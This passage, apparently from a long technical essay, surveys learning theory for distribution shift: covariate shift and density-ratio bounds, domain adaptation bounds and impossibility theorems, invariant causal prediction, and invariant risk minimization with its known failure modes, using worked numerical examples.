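training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis in the class that fits them all has error at most $\epsilon$ on the test distribution. The proof is one substitution. A hypothesis that is wrong on at least $\epsilon$ of $Q$ must be wrong on at least $\epsilon\rho$ of $P$, so the classic proof goes through with $\epsilon\rho$ in place of $\epsilon$. This also shows why the tie disappears, since two hypotheses can no longer differ noticeably at test without differing somewhere in training.

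This guarantee requires more data. For a linear rule on 99 measurements, at 5% error and 99% confidence, the explicit formula of Blumer and colleagues gave 128,000 photographs, but it gives 10.9 million if $\rho$ is $1/50$. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) similarly concludes that a finite density ratio keeps an efficiently learnable problem learnable from polynomially many samples, but that the shift could easily require orders of magnitude more data.

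Aaronson and colleagues concede that their theorem does not cover most cases people care about, because the weight ratio may be zero in those cases. They then require overlap only on the features that the learned rule and the true rule use, which introduces a preference for simple hypotheses.

### The domain adaptation bound

Research on domain adaptation usually gives the learner a second source of information: unlabelled inputs from the test distribution. A hospital with a new scanner, for example, may have thousands of new images that no doctor has yet read. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound for this setting that does not assume covariate shift. For every hypothesis $h$ in the class,

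$$R_Q(h) \;\le\; R_P(h) + \Delta(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

The term $R_P(h)$ is the training risk.

The term $\Delta(P,Q)$ is a distance between the two input distributions, and it counts only differences that matter to the class:

$$\Delta(P,Q) = \sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}} \big|\,P[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - Q[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\,\big|.$$

If two classifiers in the class disagree on 1% of training photographs and 30% of test photographs, the distance is at least 29 percentage points. (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues define a divergence twice this size and halve it in the bound.)

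The last term is the lowest joint error of any single hypothesis,

$$\lambda = \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\,\big[R_P(h) + R_Q(h)\big].$$

When $\lambda$ is large, no rule in the class has low error on both distributions, so low error on one gives no reason to expect low error on the other.

The proof compares $h$ with the hypothesis $h^*$ that achieves $\lambda$. If $h$ is wrong on a test input, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree, so $R_Q(h) \le R_Q(h^*) + Q[h\neq h^*]$. Measuring that disagreement under $P$ instead of $Q$ changes it by at most $\Delta$. On training inputs, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so $P[h\neq h^*] \le R_P(h) + R_P(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. For example, if $h$ has 3% training error, $\Delta$ is 4 percentage points, and $h^*$ errs on 1% of training inputs and 2% of test inputs, the test error of $h$ is at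 most 10%.

Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the distance. An engineer pools inputs from both sources and looks for the rule that best tells the sources apart, where each candidate rule separates inputs on which two hypotheses disagree from those on which they agree. If the best rule misclassifies 45% of the training inputs and 45% of the test inputs, the estimated distance is 10 percentage points. But for a class of VC dimension 100, with 128,000 unlabelled inputs from each source and 99% confidence, the finite-sample correction adds about 56 points. Reducing it to 5 points requires about 23 million inputs from each source. Finding the best rule is also computationally intractable for most classes, so engineers approximate it.

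Unlabelled inputs alone are not enough to estimate $\lambda$, however many there are, because it depends on the test labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls a term of this kind in the bounds it reviews "nonestimable", since quantifying it usually requires some labelled data from the test distribution.

If the class contains both the ordinary rule and the XOR rule, which disagree on every yellow-pixel photograph and no others, the distance is 1 and the bound is 100%, even for a classifier that ignores the pixel. Aaronson and colleagues object that the bound is therefore vacuous in a case where everyone expects success, and that its condition is "virtually never" satisfied in the cases people care about. The objection is fair if the bound is used to predict one classifier's error, but the bound has to hold for every hypothesis in the class, including the XOR rule, whose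 error is 100%.

A restricted class of rules can give a guarantee beyond the training support. If the true rule is a straight line and the class contains only straight lines, two distinct noiseless points fix the prediction everywhere. The assumption that the true rule belongs to a small class replaces the earlier assumption of overlap, and someone has to make it before seeing the new distribution.

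Many methods instead try to shrink the distance between the training and test distributions by training a network whose internal features have the same distribution in both. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the features match and the training error is low, but the classifier still fails on the test distribution. The paper also proves that matching the features makes some error unavoidable when label frequencies differ. For example, if dogs make up 50% of the training photographs and 90% of the test photographs, a classifier built on matched features must still output "dog" equally often in both, so its training and test error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points.

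### Interleaved points on a line

Covariate shift does not remove the need for an assumption about the joint error. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a small example in which generalisation fails even though the labels do not change, the input distributions nearly match, and each task is easy.

Twelve evenly spaced points on a line are numbered from 0 to 11. The training distribution is uniform over the odd points, all with label 0, and the test distribution is uniform over the even points, all with label 1. The hypothesis class contains the threshold classifiers, each of which outputs 1 for points to the left of some cut and 0 for points to the right.

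- Covariate shift holds, because no point has one label in training and another at test.
- Each task alone is perfectly learnable. A cut to the left of point 1 gets every training point right, and a cut to the right of point 10 gets every test point right.
- The distance is small. Two thresholds disagree exactly on the points between their cuts, where odd and even points alternate, so the two counts differ by at most one and $\Delta = 1/6$.

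Any threshold with no training error must have its cut left of point 1, so it outputs 0 for points 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and is wrong on at least five of the six test points. If the cut is also left of point 0, the threshold is wrong on all six.

Moving the threshold does not help. A threshold between points 4 and 5, for example, gets two training points and three test points wrong. Every threshold has a joint error of at least $5/6$, so the domain adaptation bound for a classifier that is perfect in training is $0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1$. With a thousand points of each kind, the distance shrinks to 0.1%, but such a classifier is wrong on at least 99.9% of the test distribution.

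The two supports in this example have no points in common, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that giving every missing point a very small probability would not change the outcome. If training produced an even point once in a million draws, the supports would coincide, yet a sample of 10,000 would still have a 99% chance of containing no even point. $B$ would be about a million, so the density-ratio bound would still hold but would give no useful limit unless the training risk were far below one in a million.

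### Two labellings that fit the same data

The domain adaptation bound gives a guarantee, even for plain ERM, when the distance between the training and test distributions and the joint error are both small. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that a learner without test labels needs both conditions, even under covariate shift.

One theorem shows that a small distance is not enough without a small joint error. For any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs, and any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a pair of a training distribution and a test input distribution at most $\epsilon$ apart that allows every learner to fail. With this pair fixed, for every learner and sample size, some labelling satisfies covariate shift and gives the learner a test error of at least 50% with probability at least 50%. The other theorem gives the same result for classes such as thresholds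 when the joint error is at most $\epsilon$ but the distance is not small.

The proof for the small distance reuses the interleaved points. The training inputs are odd points labelled 0, and the learner also receives any number of unlabelled even points. Two candidate labellings, $g$ and $g'$, both assign 0 to the odd points, but $g$ assigns 1 to the even points and $g'$ assigns 0.

1. Both labellings satisfy covariate shift, and both produce exactly the same labelled training sample and the same unlabelled test sample. The learner's output therefore cannot depend on which one is true.
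2. Whatever classifier the learner returns, each even point is wrong under exactly one of the two labellings. Its error under $g$ and its error under $g'$ add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.
3. Divide all possible samples into those after which the learner has at least 50% error under $g$ and the rest, after which it has more than 50% error under $g'$. One of these groups has probability at least one half. Choose the labelling that goes with it.

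This is the tie argument applied to a learner that knows which inputs it will face but not their labels. If the learner could assume a small joint error, it could choose $g'$, because the rule "always 0" has zero joint error under $g'$, while every threshold has a joint error of at least $5/6$ under $g$. That choice would rest entirely on the assumption about $\lambda$, since nothing in the data favours $g'$.

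Ben-David, Luu and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting. Adding this assumption to that of a small distance or a small joint error doesn't help, but combining it with substantial overlap between the inputs gives the density-ratio bound.

### Reweighting the training examples

When the test distribution emphasises different inputs, a natural remedy is to weight each training example by $Q(x)/P(x)$. Under covariate shift and full coverage, the weighted average loss on the training distribution equals the risk on the test distribution. For the wildlife camera, each night-time photograph gets weight 19 and each daytime one about 0.05, and the weighted error is 28.6%, matching the test error.

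The estimate has high variance when a few examples carry most of the weight, and it is unavailable for inputs that training never covers. Engineers also rarely know $Q(x)/P(x)$, so one method chooses weights that bring the training sample as close as possible to the unlabelled test inputs, measured by the distance in the domain adaptation bound.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe two tasks in which this method has opposite effects. In a numerical example, training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Test inputs are uniform between 0.9 and 1, and the class again consists of thresholds that output 1 to the left of the cut.

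Plain ERM puts the cut at 0.7, where it errs on 10% of training inputs, rather than at 1, where it would err on 20%. Reweighting puts the cut at 1 because it moves nearly all the weight to inputs above 0.9, where the training labels are 1.

| Correct label of the test inputs | Test error of plain ERM | Test error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

The learner sees the same labelled and unlabelled samples in both tasks, so it cannot know whether reweighting will rescue it or ruin it.

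Reweighting assumes covariate shift, and the second task violates that assumption because inputs above 0.9 have label 1 in training and 0 at test. This version of the example therefore doesn't show that reweighting can fail under covariate shift. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues fix this in the proof of their theorem on small joint error. They interleave training and test points in the region above 0.9, so that no point occurs in both and either test labelling satisfies covariate shift. The joint error stays small under either labelling, at 20% or 10% here, and both figures shrink as the intervals get narrower.

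### Sample sizes that grow with the number of possible inputs

The examples so far rely on inputs that are absent or nearly absent from training. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that generalisation can still fail under covariate shift when every test input is at least half as common in training as at test ($B \le 2$).

In one example, the training distribution is uniform over all possible inputs, half labelled 0 and half labelled 1 with no discernible pattern. The test distribution is uniform over one of these halves. The learner knows that either "always 0" or "always 1" is perfect at test, and a single labelled test example would show which, but it has only unlabelled ones. The distance for this two-rule class is zero, because the two rules disagree on every input in both distributions. The learner can find out which half the test inputs come from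 only if some input appears in both the training sample and the test sample.

Ben-David and Urner prove that under such conditions no algorithm can guarantee error $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, where $\epsilon+\delta < 1/2$, if the labelled and unlabelled examples together number fewer than

$$\sqrt{(1-2(\epsilon+\delta))\,|X|},$$

where $|X|$ is the number of possible inputs. There are $2^{100}$ possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. At 5% error and 99% confidence, the theorem requires about $10^{15}$ of them.

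This is consistent with the density-ratio bound, because both rules in the class have 50% training error, and the bound doubles that to allow 100% test error. The learner is given a small class containing a perfect rule for the test distribution, but no such class for the training distribution. Ben-David notes that if it had one, ERM on the training sample would be enough whenever the pointwise weight ratio is positive, without any data from the test distribution.

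Even when the labels have more structure, the lower bound on the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of measurements. If each of $n$ measurements is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and inputs with different labels are always at least $1/L$ apart, the bound becomes $\sqrt{(L+1)^n(1-2(\epsilon+\delta))}$. With $L = 3$, it is about 984,000 examples for 20 measurements and about a trillion for 40.

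Under these assumptions, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test input the label of the closest training input, will succeed given enough training data, even with none from the new distribution. But the term in its error bound that depends on the sample size $m$ shrinks only as $m^{-1/(n+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of measurements per input. With 20 measurements, halving that term takes about two million times as much data.

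Ben-David and Urner also show that the large samples can consist mostly of unlabelled test inputs, which are often easy to collect. One algorithm divides the space into small boxes, discards the training examples in boxes that contain no test inputs, and runs ERM on the rest. If differently labelled test inputs are well separated and some rule in the class fits them with a margin, the number of labelled examples the algorithm needs depends on VC dimension roughly as it does when the training and test distributions match.

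Unlabelled inputs can be indispensable when the classifier must come from a fixed class, perhaps because it has to be fast or easy to interpret. Suppose three points on a line have labels 1, 0 and 1 from left to right, and each appears a third of the time in training. If the classifier can only make a single cut, with either label on either side, it can separate the middle point from one neighbour but not from both. Suppose also that the test distribution produces only the middle point and one of its neighbours, equally often. A learner that does not know which neighbour will appear may choose the wrong cut and get 50% error, however many training examples it has. A few unlabelled test inputs reveal the neighbour, and the learner can then choose the cut that makes no errors. *Domain adaptation* (2012) shows more generally that any learner restricted to a fixed class can need data from the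 test distribution.

### Average cases and the option to refuse

All of these lower bounds concern the worst labelling or the worst test distribution. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, argue that worst-case analysis gives too much weight to hard but rare cases. They assume a known probability distribution over tasks, each consisting of a training distribution, a test distribution and a labelling rule, and they judge a learner by its average test error. The best learner then predicts the most probable label given everything it has seen.

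If 99% of tasks with interleaved points follow $g'$, this learner outputs 0 on the even points and is right in 99% of those tasks. If the two labellings are equally common, its average error is 50%, and even infinitely many samples would not reduce it. Dong and colleagues measure difficulty by the uncertainty that remains about test labels after the learner has seen the data, and prove that this uncertainty sets a lower limit on any learner's error. Their approach measures difficulty more realistically when someone knows how often each kind of task occurs. That knowledge does not come from the training sample, so the choice between labellings now depends on an assumed distribution over tasks.

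Another approach allows the learner to reject the task if it detects a shift. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), the algorithm examines unlabelled test inputs before deciding, and it must accept with high probability when the training and test inputs have the same distribution. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) develops such algorithms for neural networks. When they accept, they certify that the test error is nearly optimal.

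Refusal is sensible in the yellow-pixel example because the unlabelled photographs reveal the change. It helps less with the interleaved points, where the joint error $\lambda$ is $5/6$. The guarantee is relative to $\lambda$, so an algorithm could accept the task and mislabel five of the six test points without violating it.

### What each assumption provides

Every assumption in the table concerns the test distribution, so labelled training data alone cannot confirm any of them. Some can be partly checked with unlabelled test inputs.

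| Assumption | Guarantee | Can the training data check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test distributions are identical | The ordinary sample bound | No. Unlabelled test inputs can expose a change in the inputs, but not in the labels |
| Covariate shift alone | None | No. It takes test labels |
| Covariate shift, and no input more than $B$ times as common at test | Test error at most $B$ times the training risk | No. Estimating $B$ can take an unrealistic number of unlabelled test inputs |
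| Covariate shift, a positive weight ratio $\rho(\epsilon)$, and a class that contains the true rule | Test error at most $\epsilon$, from a sample sized for $\epsilon\rho$ | No. Training errors can show that the class lacks a perfect rule, but not how much the inputs overlap |
| Small distance and small joint error | Test error at most $R_P(h) + \Delta + \lambda$ | No. Unlabelled test inputs can estimate $\Delta$, but $\lambda$ takes test labels |
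| Covariate shift with only one of small distance and small joint error | None in the worst case | No. Unlabelled test inputs can estimate the distance only |
| Covariate shift, a positive pointwise weight ratio, and well-separated labels | Nearest-neighbour error that falls very slowly when there are many measurements | Only the separation of labels, and only where training inputs occur |
| A known distribution over tasks | The lowest possible average error, which may still be high | No. It takes experience of other tasks |

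## The view that the choice must come from varied data

The assumptions so far all start from a single training distribution, but real training data usually come from several. Scans come from several hospitals, for example, and wildlife photographs from dozens of cameras. One school of thought holds that the differences between such sources can guide the choice between predictors when training error cannot. A relation between scan and diagnosis that holds in every hospital so far is more likely to hold in the next one than a relation that is strong in some hospitals and weak in others. But engineers can tell these relations apart only if they know which hospital each scan came from.

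In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) object to shuffling this information away, and describe shuffling as "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". The NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers working under different conditions. MNIST, the popular dataset derived from it, mixes the writers so that the training and test sets resemble each other. This makes the i.i.d. assumption more reasonable, but it also destroys the evidence about what stays the same from writer to writer.

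Suppose green pasture appears in 80% of the cow photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. In the pooled data, a green background is good evidence of a cow. Keeping the two sets separate shows that the link between cows and pasture varies by country, while the shape of a cow presumably does not. Pasture is then a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in training but not in some environments that matter. An invariant predictor uses only features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment considered.

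### A Gaussian example

Arjovsky's thesis contains an example small enough to solve by hand. A learner predicts a number $Y$ from two measurements:

$$X_1 \sim N(0,1), \qquad Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = bY + \text{noise}.$$

The two noise terms are independent and standard normal. For example, $Y$ could be the level of a pollutant in a river, $X_1$ the amount a factory released, and $X_2$ the reading of a meter whose sensitivity $b$ differs from site to site. The training data come from two environments, with $b = 10$ and $b = 20$. At other sites $b$ can be any number, including a negative one if someone wired the meter backwards.

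In an environment with sensitivity $b$, least squares on both measurements puts a weight of $1/(b^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $b/(b^2+1)$ on $X_2$. The table compares these weights with the weight each measurement gets when the learner uses it alone.

| Training data | $X_1$, used with $X_2$ | $X_2$, used with $X_1$ | $X_2$ alone | $X_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 10$ | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.100 | 1 |
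| $b = 20$ | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 1 |
| Both, pooled | 0.185 | 0.054 | 0.060 | 1 |

The weight on $X_2$ halves from one environment to the other, whether or not $X_1$ is also used as a predictor. When $X_1$ is the only predictor, its weight is 1 in both environments and would be 1 for any other $b$.

ERM on the pooled data ignores this clue. The pooled predictor has a mean squared error of 0.185 in training, against 1 for the predictor that uses $X_1$ alone, so ERM prefers it by a wide margin. For weights $a_1$ and $a_2$, the risk at sensitivity $b$ is

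$$(1-a_1-a_2b)^2 + (1-a_2b)^2 + a_2^2.$$

At $b = -200$, the pooled predictor's risk is about 277, while the risk of using $X_1$ alone is still 1. The pooled predictor is better when $b$ lies between about 3.8 and 29.6, and worse otherwise. The risk of any linear predictor that gives $X_2$ nonzero weight grows without limit as $|b|$ increases, so only linear predictors that use $X_1$ alone have a finite worst-case risk.

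This is the same kind of failure as the surgical ink, so more data from the two sites would not help.

Minimising the worse of the two training risks, instead of their average, gives weights of 0.204 and 0.060 and an even higher risk of about 332 at $b = -200$. Arjovsky shows that, under mild conditions, such robust training amounts to reweighting the training environments, so it prepares the predictor for mixtures of the environments seen in training. The reason to drop $X_2$ comes from comparing the environments, since no mixture of those with large positive $b$ provides one.

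### Invariant causal prediction

The usual reason to expect a relation to be stable is that it is causal. The factory's release produces the pollutant by the same process at every site, whatever happens to the meter. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) start from the fact that the distribution of $Y$ given all its direct causes stays the same under any outside change that does not act on $Y$ itself. They trace this idea through earlier work, including that of Haavelmo (1944) and Schölkopf and colleagues (2012). Their own contribution is to search for stable relations and infer causes from them.

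1. Take every subset of the measured variables, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, regress $Y$ on it and test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the remaining errors are the same in every environment. Reject the subset if they are not.
3. Return the variables that appear in every subset that survives.

In the Gaussian example, the test rejects $\{X_2\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$, because their coefficients change, and accepts $\{X_1\}$. But it also accepts the empty set, because $Y$ has the same distribution at both sites. No variable belongs to both accepted sets, so the method returns nothing. If a third site had a factory whose releases varied twice as much, the variance of $Y$ there would be 5 instead of 2. The test would then reject the empty set, and the method would return $X_1$.

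The method is deliberately cautious. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability the method returns no variable outside the true set of causes. This is because the final set can contain a false cause only if the test rejected the true set. With a single environment, the empty set is always a valid answer, so the method makes no causal claim however large the sample. Peters and colleagues show that adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes that the method could in principle identify, while pooling environments can shrink it.

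They also apply the method to experiments in which biologists disabled genes one at a time. The activity of one gene clearly varied more in these experiments than in undisturbed cells, which rules out the empty set. Once they took a second gene's activity into account, the difference was no longer significant, so that gene is a plausible cause.

The main version makes substantial assumptions: the relation is linear, no hidden variable influences both $Y$ and its causes, and no environment changes how $Y$ responds to its causes. The search must also cover every subset of the variables, about a million subsets for 20 variables and a trillion for 40.

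Arjovsky's main objection is that the method makes little sense for images. A cow can appear anywhere in a photograph, so no fixed subset of pixels has a stable relation to the label, and the stable features have to be learned.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns them by splitting the predictor into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues require a single $w$ to be the best possible classifier on those features in every training environment at once:

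$$R^e(w\circ\Phi) \;\le\; R^e(v\circ\Phi) \quad \text{for every rival classifier } v \text{ and each training environment } e.$$

For squared error, the constraint means that the average label for a given value of the features is the same in every environment where that value occurs. If $\Phi$ keeps information about the pasture, the best $w$ for one country differs from the best $w$ for the other, and the constraint fails. Many representations may satisfy the constraint. If label frequencies are the same in every environment, even a useless representation that discards everything does. So IRM picks the representation with the lowest total training risk, $\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)$, among those that satisfy the constraint.

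Solving this directly is hard, because each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes $w$ at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right].$$

The derivative measures whether multiplying every prediction by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the error in that environment. In the Gaussian example, the pooled predictor's predictions are too small at $b = 10$, where the best multiplier is 1.53, and too large at $b = 20$, where it is 0.84. The derivatives are $-0.89$ and $+0.89$, so they cancel in the pooled average, and ERM leaves the predictor unchanged. IRMv1 squares the derivatives before adding them, so they no longer cancel. For the predictor that uses $X_1$ alone, the derivative is zero at every $b$.

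Arjovsky proves that if features are nearly invariant across all environments, including unseen ones, and the error in one environment is low for every feature value, then the error is low in all of them. But IRM can only enforce invariance across the training environments. To extend that invariance to all environments, Arjovsky must also assume that a useful invariant relation exists and that the training environments differ enough to expose every relation that is not invariant.

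In the linear case, with $d$ inputs and a representation of rank $r$, the theorem requires at least $d - r + d/r$ suitably varied environments, which is three for the Gaussian example. Arjovsky says that IRM succeeds there with two, but this is not quite right. The predictor $-0.796X_1 + 0.060X_2$ also satisfies the linear constraint at both $b = 10$ and $b = 20$. Its risks there are about 1.6 and 0.4, which average exactly 1, the same as for $X_1$ alone. IRM therefore also has a tie, and the wrong choice has a risk of about 358 at $b = -200$. Allowing a nonlinear $w$ would not remove the tie, because the best predictor of one Gaussian variable from another is linear, but adding an environment with any third value of $b$ would.

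Two environments can be enough in other problems. Arjovsky proves this for a binary label with a hidden discrete cause and a hidden binary effect, where the input is an unknown but invertible scrambling of the two. For almost any pair of environments in which the effect's reliability differs, a representation must discard the effect to match the full label probabilities across both. The learner then recovers the cause without being told what a cause looks like.

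### How many environments it takes

The pessimistic count is closer to the general rule. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model in which each label produces some features with a fixed distribution and $d_e$ environmental features whose distribution varies between environments. The learner observes a mixture of these features and has unlimited data from $E$ environments. If the mixture is linear and $E > d_e$, then under mild conditions IRM finds the best invariant predictor, which works in every possible environment. If $E \le d_e$ and the environments are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the IRM constraint and has strictly lower risk, so IRM ranks it above the best invariant predictor.

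For example, suppose the label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and two background features average 2 and 1 times the label in the first training environment, and 1 and 2 times the label in the second. Each feature has independent noise with standard deviation 1. Neither feature has a stable relationship with the label, but their sum averages 3 times the label in both environments, so it looks perfectly invariant. A classifier based on the sum is right about 98% of the time in training, compared with about 84% for one based on a truly invariant feature that averages 1 times the label with the same noise. In a new environment where the background features average $-2$ and $-1$ times the label, the classifier based on the sum is wrong about 98% of the time.

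A third training environment with averages of 1 and 1 would rule out this combination of background features. But each environment imposes only one condition on how the learner can combine these features, so with thousands of them it would take thousands of environments, and no one has photographs from thousands of suitably different countries.

When the features are mixed nonlinearly, even that many environments cannot prevent IRM from failing. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that does not use the environmental features on inputs typical of the training environments and behaves like the ERM solution everywhere else. With 1,000 environmental features, it can agree with the best invariant predictor on all but about three in $10^{14}$ training inputs, so its IRM penalty is negligible. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it matches the ERM solution on nearly every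 input, and if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time.

This is the tie argument applied to environments instead of a single distribution, and it has the same limit, since training may never find the bad predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues still fairly conclude that, in the nonlinear case, the IRM objective can guarantee success only if the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, and then ERM could be expected to do as well.

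All of this concerns worst-case environments. Perhaps a more modest goal, low average error on new environments of the same general kind, needs far fewer? Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, assume that training and test environments are random draws from one distribution over environments, and that the learner has unlimited data from each training environment. They prove that the excess error of even the best learner can still be as large as

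$$c\,\min\left(\frac{m-1}{Eh},\; \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{E}}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of possible inputs, $c$ is a constant, and $h$ measures how lopsided the labels are across environments. When $h$ is small, halving this error takes four times as many environments.

In the hard case behind the bound, each environment labels each input as if by tossing a biased coin, and more photographs from the same environment only repeat the same toss. If an input has label 1 in 55% of environments, a majority vote over 100 environments picks the wrong label about 16% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 does so about 0.07% of the time. A defender of invariance can fairly reply that these environments share no stable relation worth finding. The bound shows that many environments are needed to average out random variation between them, but not that many are needed to find a real invariance.

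Wang and colleagues also trained nine algorithms on coloured digits, using environments that differed in how often the colour agreed with the label. ERM's accuracy rose from 67.0% with four training environments to 72.3% with ten and 74.4% with 192. The highest achievable accuracy is 75%, because the digit's shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time. IRM also improved but remained less accurate than ERM. The test environment, where colour was uninformative, lay in the middle of the training range, so these results are weak evidence about performance outside that range.

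### Predictors that pass the test without being invariant

Learning from varied data can fail for reasons other than having too few environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Shape disagrees with the label equally often in every environment, while the reliability of colour varies.

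In the example that motivated IRM, shape indicates the wrong label 25% of the time, while colour does so 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other. ERM relies on colour, so when colour is wrong 90% of the time, its predictions are too, and its loss (half the squared error) is 0.985. IRM relies on shape, as intended, and its loss is 0.375 in every environment.

Kamath and colleagues then make shape wrong only 10% of the time, and colour wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. This should be easier, since shape is now the better signal in both environments. They compare ERM with the full IRM objective and with the linear form, in which $w$ can only rescale the features. IRMv1 approximates the linear form.

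| How often colour is wrong | Loss of ERM | Loss of full IRM | Loss of linear IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 25% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 90% (new) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Linear IRM does worse than ERM on the new environment because its constraint requires only that rescaling the predictions would not improve them in either training environment. When shape and colour disagree, its predictor outputs 0.29 or $-0.29$, depending on the shape. When the shape points to $+1$ and the colour to $-1$, the average label is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other, so the relation is not invariant. The predictor still meets the constraint because its errors in these cases offset those it makes when shape and colour agree.

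Adding any number of training environments does not fix this if colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each, because linear IRM still picks the same predictor. In experiments with neural networks on real coloured digits, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM in this setting.

The full IRM objective has a less severe problem. More than one predictor can be invariant, and the one with the lowest training risk need not have the lowest worst-case risk. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments in which one invariant predictor always has a loss of 0.47, while the loss of another ranges from just above 0.455 to just below 0.50. If the second predictor has the lower loss in all the training environments, IRM selects it.

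Sampling noise also causes problems for linear IRM. In one test, shifting the frequencies in three training environments by half a percentage point or less, to imitate finite samples, made it return the predictor that always outputs zero. Exact invariance almost never holds in a finite sample, so in practice one has to penalise departures from it, and nobody has a principled way to choose how strongly.

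The same paper also gives conditions under which invariance in training extends to new environments. Suppose there are finitely many inputs and labels, and their probabilities depend on the environment through an analytic function, one whose behaviour on any small stretch determines it everywhere. Then for almost any two training environments, a representation that is invariant across both is invariant across the whole family. A merely continuous family gives no such guarantee, even with infinitely many training environments, because it can change direction just outside the range they cover. The result therefore depends on another assumption about unseen environments, that they vary in a sufficiently regular way.

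### Data that vary without labels

Many datasets are mixtures whose sources nobody recorded. The variation between sources is still in the data, but Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that an algorithm cannot recover the environments from it without further information.

Their example again uses two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two equally common environments. In one account of the data, $X_1$ agrees with the label 75% of the time everywhere, while $X_2$ agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second account, $X_2$ agrees 85% of the time everywhere, while $X_1$ agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. The stable feature is therefore $X_1$ in the first account and $X_2$ in the second. Yet both accounts give exactly the same distribution when the environments are pooled. For instance, both features agree with the label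 63.75% of the time, because $0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.6375$ either way. With the environment labels, the agreement rates in each environment show which account is correct.

Lin and colleagues built both versions from coloured digits and tested several methods on a new environment where the unstable feature matched the label 10% of the time. EIIL first trains an ordinary model, then uses that model's mistakes to infer the environments. LfF gives more weight to examples that a first model gets wrong.

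| Method | Uses environment labels | Accuracy when shape is stable | Accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL assumes that the ordinary model relies on the spurious feature. This inductive bias happens to suit the first version, which is the standard benchmark, so EIIL does well there. In the second version, the ordinary model relies mostly on the stable feature, and EIIL discards that feature.

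Lin and colleagues prove that such a rival account exists for any pooled distribution in which the spurious features are related to the label. They propose recording extra information about each example, such as when or where it was collected, from which the algorithm learns the split that makes unstable features look as unstable as possible. Splitting a dataset at random would not help, because the halves have the same distribution, and splitting on something that the label influences can destroy the relation one is looking for. Peters and colleagues allow a split on a variable that $Y$ does not affect, such as one that precedes it in time, but choosing one requires knowing that much about how the data arose.

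### Whether robust agents must learn causes

The argument so far has gone from causes to robustness, and Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a converse in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Suppose an agent, meaning a system that makes decisions to pursue an objective, decides optimally under a large enough set of changes to its surroundings. Then in almost all cases, an observer can use those decisions alone to reconstruct a causal model of the surroundings, which is a graph showing which variables directly influence which, with the associated probabilities. The model covers every variable that influences the agent's success, including ones the agent never observes.

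The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether $Y$ will be 0 or 1, and setting $X$ to 1 makes $Y = 1$ with probability 0.7. An experimenter tells the agent that $X$ has been set to 1 and that $Y$ will also be forced to 0 with probability $p$. Betting on 1 is best as long as $0.7(1-p)$ exceeds 0.5, so an optimal agent switches its bet at $p \approx 0.286$. An observer who sees the switch can calculate the 0.7 from that value of $p$. With enough such mixtures of interventions, the observer can recover the whole graph.

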